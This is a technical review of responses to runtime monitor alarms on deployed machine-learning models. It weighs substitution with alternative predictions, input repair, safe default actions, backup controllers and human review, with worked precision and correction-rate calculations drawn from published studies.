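# Automatic alternative predictions and human review after a deployed model raises an alarm

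## What can happen after an alarm

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples and then applies it to new cases. It may label photographs, steer a car or mark a suspected fracture on an X-ray, and some of its outputs will be wrong. A *monitor* is a component that checks the reliability of each output while the model is in use. If an output appears unreliable, the monitor raises an *alarm*, a signal that the output is probably wrong.

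After an alarm, the system can keep the output, replace it with a different one it generates itself, take a fixed cautious action, pass control to a simpler program, or send the case to a person. Choosing among these is hard mainly because the alarm doesn't show what the right answer is and may itself be mistaken.

### Working without the right answer

Developers test a model on examples whose right answers they already know, usually because people labelled them beforehand. After deployment, the model works on live inputs that nobody has labelled. For example, a car uses a model to classify road signs because the right answers are not otherwise available.

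The monitor can therefore only predict whether the model's output is wrong. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) treats the monitor as a second prediction model. It takes in the input and the first model's output, and returns 1 if it predicts that the output is wrong and 0 otherwise. This prediction can itself be wrong. An alarm on a wrong output is a *true alarm*, and an alarm on a right output is a *false alarm*. The *true-alarm rate* is the share of wrong outputs that trigger an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that do. A monitor with a true-alarm rate of 60% misses four errors in ten, and those errors go through with no response.

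A system with no monitor may fail without any warning. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a perception network that failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult driving scenarios, each time with no internal warning. During one episode of glare, the network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. A separate monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures.

### What a monitor measures

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, normally gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. It then outputs the class with the highest score. The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever the highest score falls below a threshold.

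However, models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) examined the errors of a standard classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its confidence was above 80% in 63% of the errors and above 70% in 75% of them, so a monitor with a 70% confidence threshold would have missed that 75%.

Other monitors check the model's input instead of its output, on the theory that models fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any value is at the far extremes of those in the training images. A separate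 set of rules compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach the model was designed for. The two checks catch different problems. For example, the rules cannot detect fog or blur in an image, because neither changes the position data.

Dario and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A model may handle a strange image correctly and then fail on an ordinary one. Some monitors therefore look for signs of failure inside the model. A deep neural network computes its output through a series of layers, and the intermediate layers sometimes point to a different class from the final one. Xiao and colleagues show a network that labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1, although two of its three intermediate layers had features typical of a 6. Their tool, SelfChecker, raises an alarm when most of a selected set of layers conflict with the output. With video,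 a monitor can also compare successive frames. A road sign whose label flips from 30 to 80 and back within a second is suspect, even if the scores are high.

### One blurred sign, five responses

Suppose a car approaches a sign with a speed limit of 30. Rain on the lens has blurred the image, the sign classifier outputs 80, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The system can keep the output. The car then takes the limit to be 80, as it would with no monitor. That is a bad result here, but the system cannot distinguish this case from a false alarm, where the sign does show 80 and keeping the output is the only response with no downside.

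After an alarm, the system can instead generate an *alternative prediction*, a different output that Xiao and colleagues call "advice". In *substitution*, the system uses this alternative in place of the original output without asking anyone. If the sign's correct label is 30, an alternative of 30 corrects the error, but an alternative of 50 is another error. The *correction rate* is the share of true alarms for which the alternative prediction is right. It excludes false alarms, where the original output was already right. If the sign has only one correct label, substitution after a false alarm always introduces an error.

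A *safe default action* is a fixed, cautious response that doesn't depend on finding the right answer. The car might slow to the lowest limit that applies on roads of that type, or pull over and stop. If the alarm was false, slowing down means the car drives needlessly slowly through an 80 zone, which annoys its passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

A *backup controller* is a simpler, better understood controller that takes over from the learned one. It keeps driving the car, whereas a safe default action is a single set manoeuvre. For example, a backup controller might hold the lane and keep its distance from the car ahead at a modest speed, without using the sign classifier. *Automated fallback* is the general term for any response to an alarm that doesn't involve a person, including substitution, safe default actions and backup controllers.

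The system can instead pass the case to a person, which is called *deferral*. The person then decides the case, which is called *human review*. For example, a driver or a remote operator looks at the sign and sees a 30. The person can also be wrong, and needs time to decide, while a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. Johnsen and colleagues suggest human review for the small share of outputs that an accurate monitor would flag. They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

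The cause of the alarm limits which of these can work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that a vehicle may need to handle a blurred sign differently from a kind of sign it has never met. The classifier has a correct label for the blurred 30 sign, so a clearer view may recover it. It may have no correct label for a Chinese sign if the car was built for the European market, and then every alternative prediction from the same classifier is wrong. The responses that Hodge and colleagues name for a deployed system are asking a human operator to intervene and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance.

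The options are similar for robots. Surveying the field in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) list recovery, safe termination and human takeover among the ways to deal with a failed action. They add that fewer human interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

### How many alarms are true

An automated fallback responds the same way to true and false alarms because the system cannot distinguish them, and a human reviewer spends time on both. The usefulness of either response therefore depends largely on precision, the share of alarms that are true. Precision depends on how often the model errs as well as on the quality of the monitor.

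Suppose a monitor flags 60% of a model's wrong outputs (its true-alarm rate) and 2% of its right ones (its false-alarm rate). These rates are close to the averages that Xiao and colleagues measured for SelfChecker on image classifiers. If the model errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, the monitor raises 30 true alarms on the 50 wrong outputs and 19 false alarms on the 950 right ones. If the developers then improve the model until it errs in only 1% of cases, the monitor raises 6 true alarms on the 10 wrong outputs and about 20 false alarms on the 990 right ones.

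| Model's error rate | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | 23% |

The monitor is exactly as good in the last row as in the first. The better model has left it fewer errors to find and more right outputs to question. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *t* the true-alarm rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

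*et* / (*et* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

With the rates in the example, the share drops below one half once the model errs in fewer than about 3.2% of cases.

Replacing every alarmed output with an alternative prediction can introduce more errors than it fixes. At an error rate of 1%, substitution could fix at most 6 errors and would spoil about 20 correct outputs. At 5%, the alternative prediction would have to be right for 19 of the 30 true alarms (63%) for substitution to fix as many errors as it introduced.

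Catching more errors does little to reduce the share of alarms that are false. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) predicted 98% of a self-driving system's misbehaviours, up to three seconds ahead. With that true-alarm rate, a 2% false-alarm rate and a 1% error rate, there would still be about 20 false alarms for every 10 true ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. If it fell from 2% to 0.2% in the original example, about 2 false alarms would remain beside the 6 true ones.

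Small tests can miss false alarms. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* raised none in 100 ordinary scenarios, but a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would have about a 13% chance of the same result.

The example holds both rates fixed while the model improves, but in practice they can change together. On a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong in only 0.64% of cases, SelfChecker's false-alarm rate was 0.23%, so about 64% of its alarms were still true. Operators have to measure the share of true alarms on their own system.

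### Where the question came from

The question of who or what should act on an alarm took its present form in research on self-driving cars. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presented a monitor called SelfOracle, built mainly on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle averages the rebuilding error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. The researchers used a statistical fit to normal driving to set the threshold for a chosen rate of expected false alarms, such as 5% of normal conditions.

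SelfOracle was tested with three driving models on three simulated tracks, with added darkness, rain, fog and snow. An alarm counted as true if it came early enough before the car crashed or left the road. The version with the highest detection rate caught 77% of these events, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. It raised 405 true alarms and 1,027 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms were true. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 619, but it also cut the true ones to 294, so the share of true alarms rose only to 32%. Some of the false alarms were due to the test itself, in which light rain or fog often made a scene look unfamiliar without causing the car to fail.

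Stocco and colleagues called what should follow an alarm "healing". The alarm goes to the human driver if there is one, or to the main self-driving component if the car is fully autonomous. The driver or component should then bring the vehicle to a safe state, which the researchers argued requires early warning. Their test reserved more than four seconds between the alarm and the accident for countermeasures, but it did not include the countermeasures themselves. They left healing inside the simulator to future work.

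When Xiao and colleagues described SelfOracle a year later, they mentioned only that a person becomes involved after an alarm. Their own monitor, SelfChecker, instead offered an alternative prediction taken from the model's layers. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, which introduced SelfChecker++, an extension that repairs the flagged input and runs the model again. They wrote that most earlier monitors do nothing further with an input that has triggered an alarm, and that only SelfOracle brings in a person. They called human involvement "ideal", but because "humans are not always available to provide input", they regarded automatically generated advice as "an important and necessary way of coping with runtime alarms".

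Stocco and colleagues want an automatic response to keep the car safe, even if the correct output is never known, whereas Xiao and colleagues want the response to supply the correct output. Their different tasks partly explain this. A handwritten digit has one correct label, but the best steering angle at a given moment is generally unknown. When Xiao and colleagues tried SelfChecker on SelfOracle's driving data, they could test its alarms but not its alternative predictions, because the data label each stretch of driving as normal or anomalous and do not record how the car should have steered.

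## Alternative predictions from the model's own layers

SelfChecker takes its alternative prediction from the intermediate layers of the model it monitors. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) motivated this approach. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of image networks, so that each of these layers produced a label. Often an early label was already right and the remaining layers didn't change it. But in about half of misclassifications, later layers turned a right label into a wrong one, which the researchers called the destructive effect of "overthinking".

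Half is an upper limit on the share of errors a system can repair this way, because it counts every error for which at least one internal classifier was right. With several classifiers, one will sometimes be right by luck, and a deployed system has to pick the right layer without knowing the answer.

### How SelfChecker works

The developers set up SelfChecker after training the model, and it leaves the model unchanged. They need the training images and a validation set of labelled images that were not used to train the model.

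The first step is to record what each class looks like at each layer. A layer's output for one image is a list of numbers, one per neuron. SelfChecker runs all the training images of one class through the model and stores these lists, after dropping neurons whose values barely vary. It then fits a density function to them, which is high for outputs close to many stored ones and low for outputs unlike any of them. For a single number *x* and *m* stored values *x*₁, …, *xₘ*, the estimate is

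*f̂*(*x*) = (1 / *mh*) Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *xᵢ*) / *h*),

where *K* is the Gaussian bell curve and *h*, the bandwidth, sets its width. In effect, the method centres a bell curve on every stored value and averages the curves. A large *h* gives a smooth, flat estimate and a small one gives a spiky estimate. The same idea extends to lists of numbers. A model with 16 layers and ten classes needs 160 of these functions.

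For each new image, SelfChecker computes the density of every class at every layer. The class with the highest density is that layer's *inferred class*. For the handwritten 6 that a network labelled as a 1, the inferred classes at the three layers were 1, 6 and 6. For a 3 that the same network labelled correctly, they were 3, 3 and 2, so one disagreeing layer is weak evidence of an error.

Some layers are more useful than others, so SelfChecker searches for a good set for each label the model can output. It takes the validation images that received that label, tries every combination of layers (65,535 for 16 layers), and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score. This score is 2*T* / (2*T* + *M* + *F*) for *T* true alarms, *M* missed errors and *F* false alarms.

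Xiao and colleagues tested this choice of layers on VGG-16, a 16-layer network that classifies pictures of clothing. The selected layers gave 317 true alarms and 329 false ones. Using all the layers gave 209 true alarms and 230 false ones, and picking the same number of layers at random gave 280 and 482.

The alarm itself starts with a majority vote. SelfChecker computes a confidence ratio for the model's output:

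δ = (selected layers whose inferred class equals the output) / (all selected layers).

If δ is below 0.5, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm. (In the published pseudocode an exact tie also raises one.)

The alternative comes from a second, weighted vote. Suppose the model's output is *p*. For every class *t* that might be the right one, SelfChecker has a separate set of layers, chosen because they best identified *t* in validation images that the model had labelled *p*. The score of *t* is

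weight(*p*, *t*) × (layers in that set whose inferred class is *t*) / (layers in that set).

For a class *t* other than *p*, the weight has two factors: how often *t* was the right label when the model wrongly output *p* and a provisional alarm followed, and how accurately the chosen layers identified *t* in those cases. The weights therefore reflect which classes the model tends to confuse. For example, a handwritten 1 is easily mistaken for a 7 but seldom for a 2, so class 1 gets a high weight after an output of 7 and a low weight after an output of 2. The class with the highest score becomes the candidate alternative.

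The candidates also include the model's own output *p*. If *p* gets the highest score, SelfChecker cancels the provisional alarm. If the first vote raises no alarm, SelfChecker repeats the weighted vote with layers and weights fitted to such cases, and raises an alarm if a class other than *p* gets the highest score.

On the clothing pictures with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, the second check reduced false alarms from 323 to 91 but also cancelled 26 of the 402 true ones. The share of alarms that were true rose from 55% to 81%. This matters a great deal if every alarm stops a car or calls a person. If each alarm had only replaced the model's output with the alternative prediction, the cancelled alarms would have been harmless, because the two were the same.

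### What the 2021 tests found

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and image collection, each with 10,000 test images. On average, it flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of right ones. ConfidNet, the best earlier monitor by F1 score, flagged 54.30% of the wrong ones and had more false alarms in every combination.

The averages combine tasks with very different false-alarm rates. In the two combinations that used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the rates were 6.57% and 7.09%. In the other eight, which had ten classes each, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.84% and the true-alarm rate averaged 55%.

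The researchers tested the alternative predictions by comparing each model's accuracy with and without SelfChecker's advice. With the advice, accuracy on the ten-class datasets rose by about 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.34 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 0.65 points.

They gave two reasons for the fall. Finding the right class among 100 is harder, and CIFAR-100 left only 100 validation images per class, against 1,000 for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. In their experience, the advice helped only when there were more than 200 validation images per class. Fewer images per class mean fewer examples of each confusion of one class with another. Ten classes allow 90 different confusions, and VGG-16 makes about 780 errors in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, or nearly nine per confusion on average. With 100 classes there are 9,900 possible confusions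 and about 3,300 errors, so most of the weights are based on one example or none.

The tests also omit an obvious comparison with the class that the model scored second-highest. That class is the simplest alternative after an alarm, because a classifier already ranks its classes by score. Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker's advice only with the original output, so their results do not show whether using the layers is better than choosing the second-ranked class.

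The driving tests used two networks that output a steering angle, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. An angle has no classes to vote on, so the task was reduced to telling normal driving from anomalous driving. On DAVE-2, SelfChecker raised 201 true alarms and missed only 2 anomalies, whereas SelfOracle raised 156 true alarms. The published F1 scores imply about 400 false alarms for SelfChecker and 310 for SelfOracle, so about one alarm in three was true for each. SelfChecker caught more anomalies because it raised more alarms overall.

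These tests covered only alarms, not alternative steering decisions, but Xiao and colleagues still used driving to defend the small accuracy gains. They argued that a car makes tens of decisions per second, and a gain of 0.2 points means 20 fewer errors in 10,000 decisions. However, the gain was measured on separate photographs, while a car's camera records a stream of nearly identical frames, where an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. The researchers also wrote that SelfChecker must get faster for real-time use. A check took about 68 milliseconds on DAVE-2, partly because SelfChecker has to analyse 32 frames before it can raise an alarm.

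### How often the alternative is right

Xiao and colleagues did not publish a correction rate, but it can be derived from their tables. The derived counts below are approximate because the published rates are rounded averages of three runs.

VGG-16 labeled 92.17% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which left 783 errors in 10,000 images. SelfChecker flagged 49.30% of the errors, or about 386 true alarms. It also flagged 1.16% of the 9,217 correct ones, or about 107 false alarms.

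SelfChecker raises an alarm only if its alternative prediction differs from the model's output, so replacing the output with the alternative turns all of the roughly 107 false alarms into errors. Accuracy still rose from 92.17% to 92.41%, a net gain of 24 images. The alternatives must therefore have corrected about 107 + 24 = 131 errors, or about 34% of the 386 true alarms.

Of the 493 alarms, the alternative was right in 131 and the original output was right in 107. Neither was right in the other 255, so substitution replaced one wrong label with another in more than half of the alarms.

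On CIFAR-100, the same network gets 3,321 of 10,000 images wrong. SelfChecker raised about 2,797 true alarms and 439 false ones, and the number of correct predictions fell by 63. It therefore corrected about 439 − 63 = 376 errors, or about 13% of the true alarms. Guessing among the 99 other classes would be right only about 1% of the time, but the 13% rate was still too low to offset the false alarms.

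These cases follow a general rule. If a system substitutes the alternative after *T* true alarms and *F* false ones, and the correction rate is *c*, it gains *cT* right outputs and loses *F*. Accuracy rises only if

*c* > *F* / *T*.

The correction rate has to exceed the number of false alarms divided by the number of true alarms. This break-even point was about 28% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. The table also includes results for the same network on handwritten digits and clothing.

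| Images (VGG-16) | True alarms | False alarms | Net change in right outputs | Errors corrected | Correction rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84 | 31 | +34 | 65 | 77% | 37% |
| Clothing | 293 | 81 | +3 | 84 | 29% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 386 | 107 | +24 | 131 | 34% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,797 | 439 | −63 | 376 | 13% | 16% |

Substitution clearly helped only on the digits. On clothing, it changed 165 outcomes for a net gain of 3 correct images. The gain of 24 on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a single test of this size would have about a one in eight chance of producing a gap at least that large. Across all eight ten-class combinations, the correction rate was about 23%, above the 19% needed to break even.

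Substitution cannot raise accuracy where false alarms outnumber true ones, because the correction rate cannot exceed 100%. If each flagged decision had a single right answer, this would rule out substitution for DAVE-2 even with a perfect alternative. With only two classes, the alternative is the other class, which is right after every true alarm, so substitution raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the alarms are true.

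Accuracy also weights all errors equally. The 131 corrections and 107 new errors on CIFAR-10 fall on different images, and for each new error, a user who was right to trust the original output gets a wrong one instead. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on whether a human reviewer could do better than 34%.

### Running SelfChecker again

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce SelfChecker and a monitor called DeepInfer, and found both difficult to run outside their original setting. The public SelfChecker package contained one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one model for it, an eight-layer network. Its code mixed raising alarms with calculating scores so thoroughly that the team could not extract a list of the flagged images, only the totals.

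On that one network the results were close to the original. SelfChecker raised 1,251 true alarms and 239 false ones, while the rates published in 2021 imply about 1,210 and 164. Pinconschi and colleagues regarded the differences as minor, which is reasonable for a test of alarms, but they matter for substitution. The 2021 figures imply a correction rate of about 15% on this network and a break-even point just under 14%, for a net gain of only 18 images. With the alarm counts from the rerun, the break-even point rises to 19%, and a 15% correction rate would mean a net loss of about 50 images. The replication did not test the alternatives, so it does not show whether the correction rate stayed at 15%.

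The team also tried SelfChecker on 29 models that classify rows of a table, such as bank customers or loan applicants. SelfChecker crashed during density estimation until they changed that step. It then flagged more than 70% of the correct outputs for 11 of the 12 bank models, and every output of one of them.

Those figures need caution because the results list exactly 538 wrong outputs for each of the 12 bank models, while the study's description of the models lists error counts from 189 to 538. Most of the alarms therefore cannot have been scored against the model's actual errors. The CIFAR-10 counts do not have this problem.

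The time and memory measurements are easier to interpret. Preparing SelfChecker for the small CIFAR-10 network took 32 minutes and used about 40 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Checking the test images took another 23 minutes, or roughly 0.14 seconds per image, about five times as long as Xiao and colleagues measured on different hardware.

### Repairing the computation instead

SelfChecker picks a label by a vote across the model's layers. Later researchers have asked where in the network an error arises, and whether a system can correct it there and let the model finish its computation.

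*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier that was wrong on 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, served as a reference and labelled 145 of the 163 correctly. For each of these 145 images, the researchers took the classifier's internal representation just before its last layer, translated it into CLIP's format, and had CLIP name the class from that.

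In 84 cases CLIP still found the right class, so the earlier layers had kept the necessary information and the error arose in the last layer. In the other 61, the earlier layers had already lost that information. To test the method, the researchers damaged the last layer in one copy of the classifier and the earlier layers in another. The method traced more than 90% of the resulting errors to the correct part of the network.

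This is better evidence than the overthinking result that many errors are repairable from within, because it uses one fixed way of reading the representation and does not pick the best layer in hindsight. But it still starts from errors that the researchers already knew about. When Hu and colleagues tried to detect ordinary errors at run time, their monitor caught only 16.3% of them overall and wrongly flagged about 5% of the right outputs. (They also give detection rates of at least 50% for every single class, which cannot combine to 16.3%, so the true figure is uncertain.)

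*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) attempts repair more directly. It changes the activations of individual neurons while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. The method is meant to be general, but the paper tests its repairs on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail.

DeepProv first records which neurons are active, and how strongly, on normal and on attacked inputs. A second neural network learns to tell the two kinds of record apart, and an analysis of its decisions identifies the neurons that matter most. DeepProv then switches off neurons that are active only under attack and moves the values of other suspect neurons to what is typical for normal inputs. It keeps a change only if accuracy rises more on attacked inputs than it falls on normal ones.

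The repairs raised a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy under a simple attack called FGSM from 5.89% to 73.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 97.70% to 97.11%. But repairs tuned to one attack did not always work against another. A set tuned to APGD-DLR left accuracy under FGSM at 9.16%.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also tested ResNet18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10. There they had to add a detector that decides when to apply the repairs, so false alarms are a problem again. Accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 11.08% to 64.72%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 87.94% to 84.46%. The loss on normal images is given as 1–2% in the paper's text, but as about 2 to 3.5 points in its tables.

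The repairs raise expected accuracy by 53.6 points on attacked inputs and lower it by 3.5 points on normal ones, so they help overall only if more than about 6% of all inputs are attacks of this kind. For the digit classifier, the threshold is below 1%. DeepProv has not been shown to correct ordinary errors, so a system that encounters only those would have no reason to use these repairs.

Another design replaces SelfChecker's vote with a trained model. In *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025), a second classifier learns to predict the true label from the first model's hidden features, using examples that were not in the first model's training set. Monitors that learn from the original training set have few errors to learn from when the first model is accurate, and using new examples avoids this weakness. The second classifier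 can override the first model's label when the estimated chance of error is high.

All of these methods depend on good alarms, and monitors that read internal activations are still unreliable. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) presents a newer monitor for CIFAR-10. It averaged 79.0% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation of right and wrong outputs. The spread across three training runs was 25.3 points, so a developer who trains the monitor once may get a very good one or a nearly useless one.

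### Right answers inside language models

Researchers use *probes* to look for correct answers that a language model has internally but does not output. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the model's internal activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes found the correct answer to arithmetic questions more than 90% of the time, about as well as they predicted the model's output. But the activations also contain the numbers in the question, so a probe may have learned to do the arithmetic itself. That would hardly matter when replacing the model's output with the probe's answer, as long as the answer is right, but it would matter for any claim that the model already had the answer and for questions that a small classifier cannot solve alone.

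*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring a correction rate, because it tests a probe only on cases that the model got wrong. The probe found the right answer in 73.9% of them, in a task with about 50 candidates. That is more than twice SelfChecker's rate on CIFAR-10. At that rate, substitution would still increase accuracy even if a monitor raised up to 74 false alarms for every 100 true ones. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers knew which cases were errors and trained the probe on cases of exactly that kind.

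Sometimes a much simpler repair is enough. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that had to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model always answered yes, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But the gap between its scores for yes and no was usually larger when the conclusion did follow. Subtracting a constant from that gap raised accuracy to 81.0%, without a probe or an alarm.

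Simple comparisons can also show that a probe is less successful than it appears. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four generated answers to each question and picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. A rule that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final line, picked a correct answer for 35. Most of the probe's advantage over random choice came from avoiding answers that were not finished properly.

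Detecting a wrong answer does not by itself produce a better one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), internal activations predicted very well whether a model would change its answer when given the chance. But the changed answers were right only 29–34% of the time, and the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which changes would succeed.

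## Alternative predictions from a repaired input, a second attempt or another model

SelfChecker looks for a better answer in a computation the model has already finished. After an alarm, a system can also run a new computation. It can clean up the input and run the model on the result, have the same model make a second attempt, or send the case to a different model.

### Repairing the input

A model may fail on a blurred or altered image only because the image looks unlike its training data. SelfChecker++ replaces such an image with a similar one that looks more like the training data, then runs the unchanged model on the replacement. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the model labelled a handwritten 7 with a crooked middle bar as a 1. The replacement had a straighter bar and a sharper corner, and the model labelled it as a 7.

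The replacement comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real training images. As training continues, the generator's images become more like the training data.

SelfChecker++ raises alarms in the same way as SelfChecker. After an alarm on an image *x*, it searches for the list of numbers *z* whose generated image *G*(*z*) is closest to *x*, by minimising

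‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖².

The search starts from two random lists and adjusts each in 200 small steps, each in the direction that reduces the difference fastest. SelfChecker++ then runs the model on the closer of the two resulting images and uses the model's label as the alternative prediction. The generator has learned to produce only images like those in the training set, so the closest match tends to keep the object's general shape but lose the blur or an attacker's changes.

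Xiao and colleagues tested this on three image collections, each combined with four kinds of adversarial image. The model alone averaged 48.68% accuracy. It does much better on normal images, so about half of each test set must have been adversarial. Accuracy was 51.20% with SelfChecker's layer vote and 69.57% with SelfChecker++. When the researchers repaired every image, whether or not it had triggered an alarm, accuracy was only 55.27%.

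| Images | Model alone | SelfChecker | Repair after an alarm | Repair of every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 51.6% | 54.5% | 83.9% | 73.4% |
| Clothing | 46.3% | 48.8% | 67.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 27.2% |

The CIFAR-10 results show why repair should wait for an alarm. The published alarm rates imply that the model's original label was right for only about 4% of the flagged images, but for about 79% of the others. The model was right on about 27% of repaired images, so repair greatly improves accuracy on flagged images but greatly reduces it on the rest. Xiao and colleagues attribute this loss to the generator, which leaves out some details that the model needs to recognise the object.

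False alarms also do less damage here than with SelfChecker, because a repaired image may get the same label again, while SelfChecker's alternative always differs from the original output. If *F* / *T* is the ratio of false to true alarms and *d* is the share of false alarms after which the alternative is wrong, the break-even correction rate falls from *F* / *T* to *d* × *F* / *T*.

The correction rate of SelfChecker++ works out at 22–27% on CIFAR-10 and 53–62% on clothing, depending on how many false alarms ended in a wrong label. The digit results are inconsistent. In the test with an attack called PGD, the model was wrong on 47% of the images and SelfChecker++ flagged 40% of those errors. Correcting every flagged error would have raised accuracy by 19 points, but the published gain is 36 points.

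All of these test sets mix normal and adversarial images, so the results don't show how often repair corrects an ordinary error. It may correct ordinary errors less often than adversarial ones, because a misclassified normal image may contain no blur or tampering to remove. Repair also fails on objects missing from the training data. A generator trained on European road signs would turn a Chinese sign into the most similar European one, which the model might then label with high confidence. An attacker who knows about the repair step may also be able to design images that still fool the model after repair.

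A check that ended in a repair took 68 milliseconds on the smallest network, including 42 for the repair itself, and 259 milliseconds on the 20-layer network, including 217 for the repair. Xiao and colleagues consider this acceptable for medical images or airport security, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 3.6 metres in 259 milliseconds.

### Asking the same model again

A language model can review its own answer and write a new one, which researchers call self-correction. Self-correction is *intrinsic* if the model gets no new information between the two attempts.

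*JevCascade* (2026) examines models that choose from a list of options without writing out their reasoning. A second attempt with a shorter list adds nothing if the remaining options keep their relative scores, because the first scores already determine the second answer. A model that writes out its reasoning has more to gain from a second attempt, since it can check its first answer or try another method.

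*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains and losses from self-correction for five language models. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer, on some tests after writing a critique of it. There was no monitor, so the models revised every answer.

The models did best on SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.64% to 93.59% without making any of its right answers wrong. Across the five models, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it never turned more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

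The results were much weaker on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives each figure as a share of all questions.

| Model | Right at first | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.75% | 9.75% | 8.50% | 26.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.00% | 13.25% | 12.75% | 34.50% |
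| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.00% | 3.25% | 7.00% | 42.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.00% | 9.75% | 15.50% | 47.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.00% | 2.93% | 4.00% | 85.07% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 38% of its right answers and corrected 20% of its wrong ones. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers. Those four had been right on fewer than 17% of the questions, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. All five still improved slightly overall, because they had so many wrong answers to correct.

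A monitor could prevent much of this damage by limiting revision to flagged answers. If flagged answers behave like the rest, the rule for repaired inputs applies here. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then gain from revision on the BBEH questions only if more than about 66% of the alarms were true. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which rarely replaced a right answer, the threshold is about 12%. The real thresholds may be higher, because the answers that a monitor flags may be the hardest to correct.

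It isn't clear whether stronger models are better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors, because stronger models make deeper errors. Stav and colleagues found mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected 9% of its errors on open-ended BBEH questions, the lowest share of the five models, but 25% on the multiple-choice ones, the second highest.

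In the word game Codenames, there is no clear right answer to check a clue against. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

### Revising with outside evidence

Revision works better when the model receives new information about its first attempt. Programming is the clearest case, because running the code against tests shows which ones fail.

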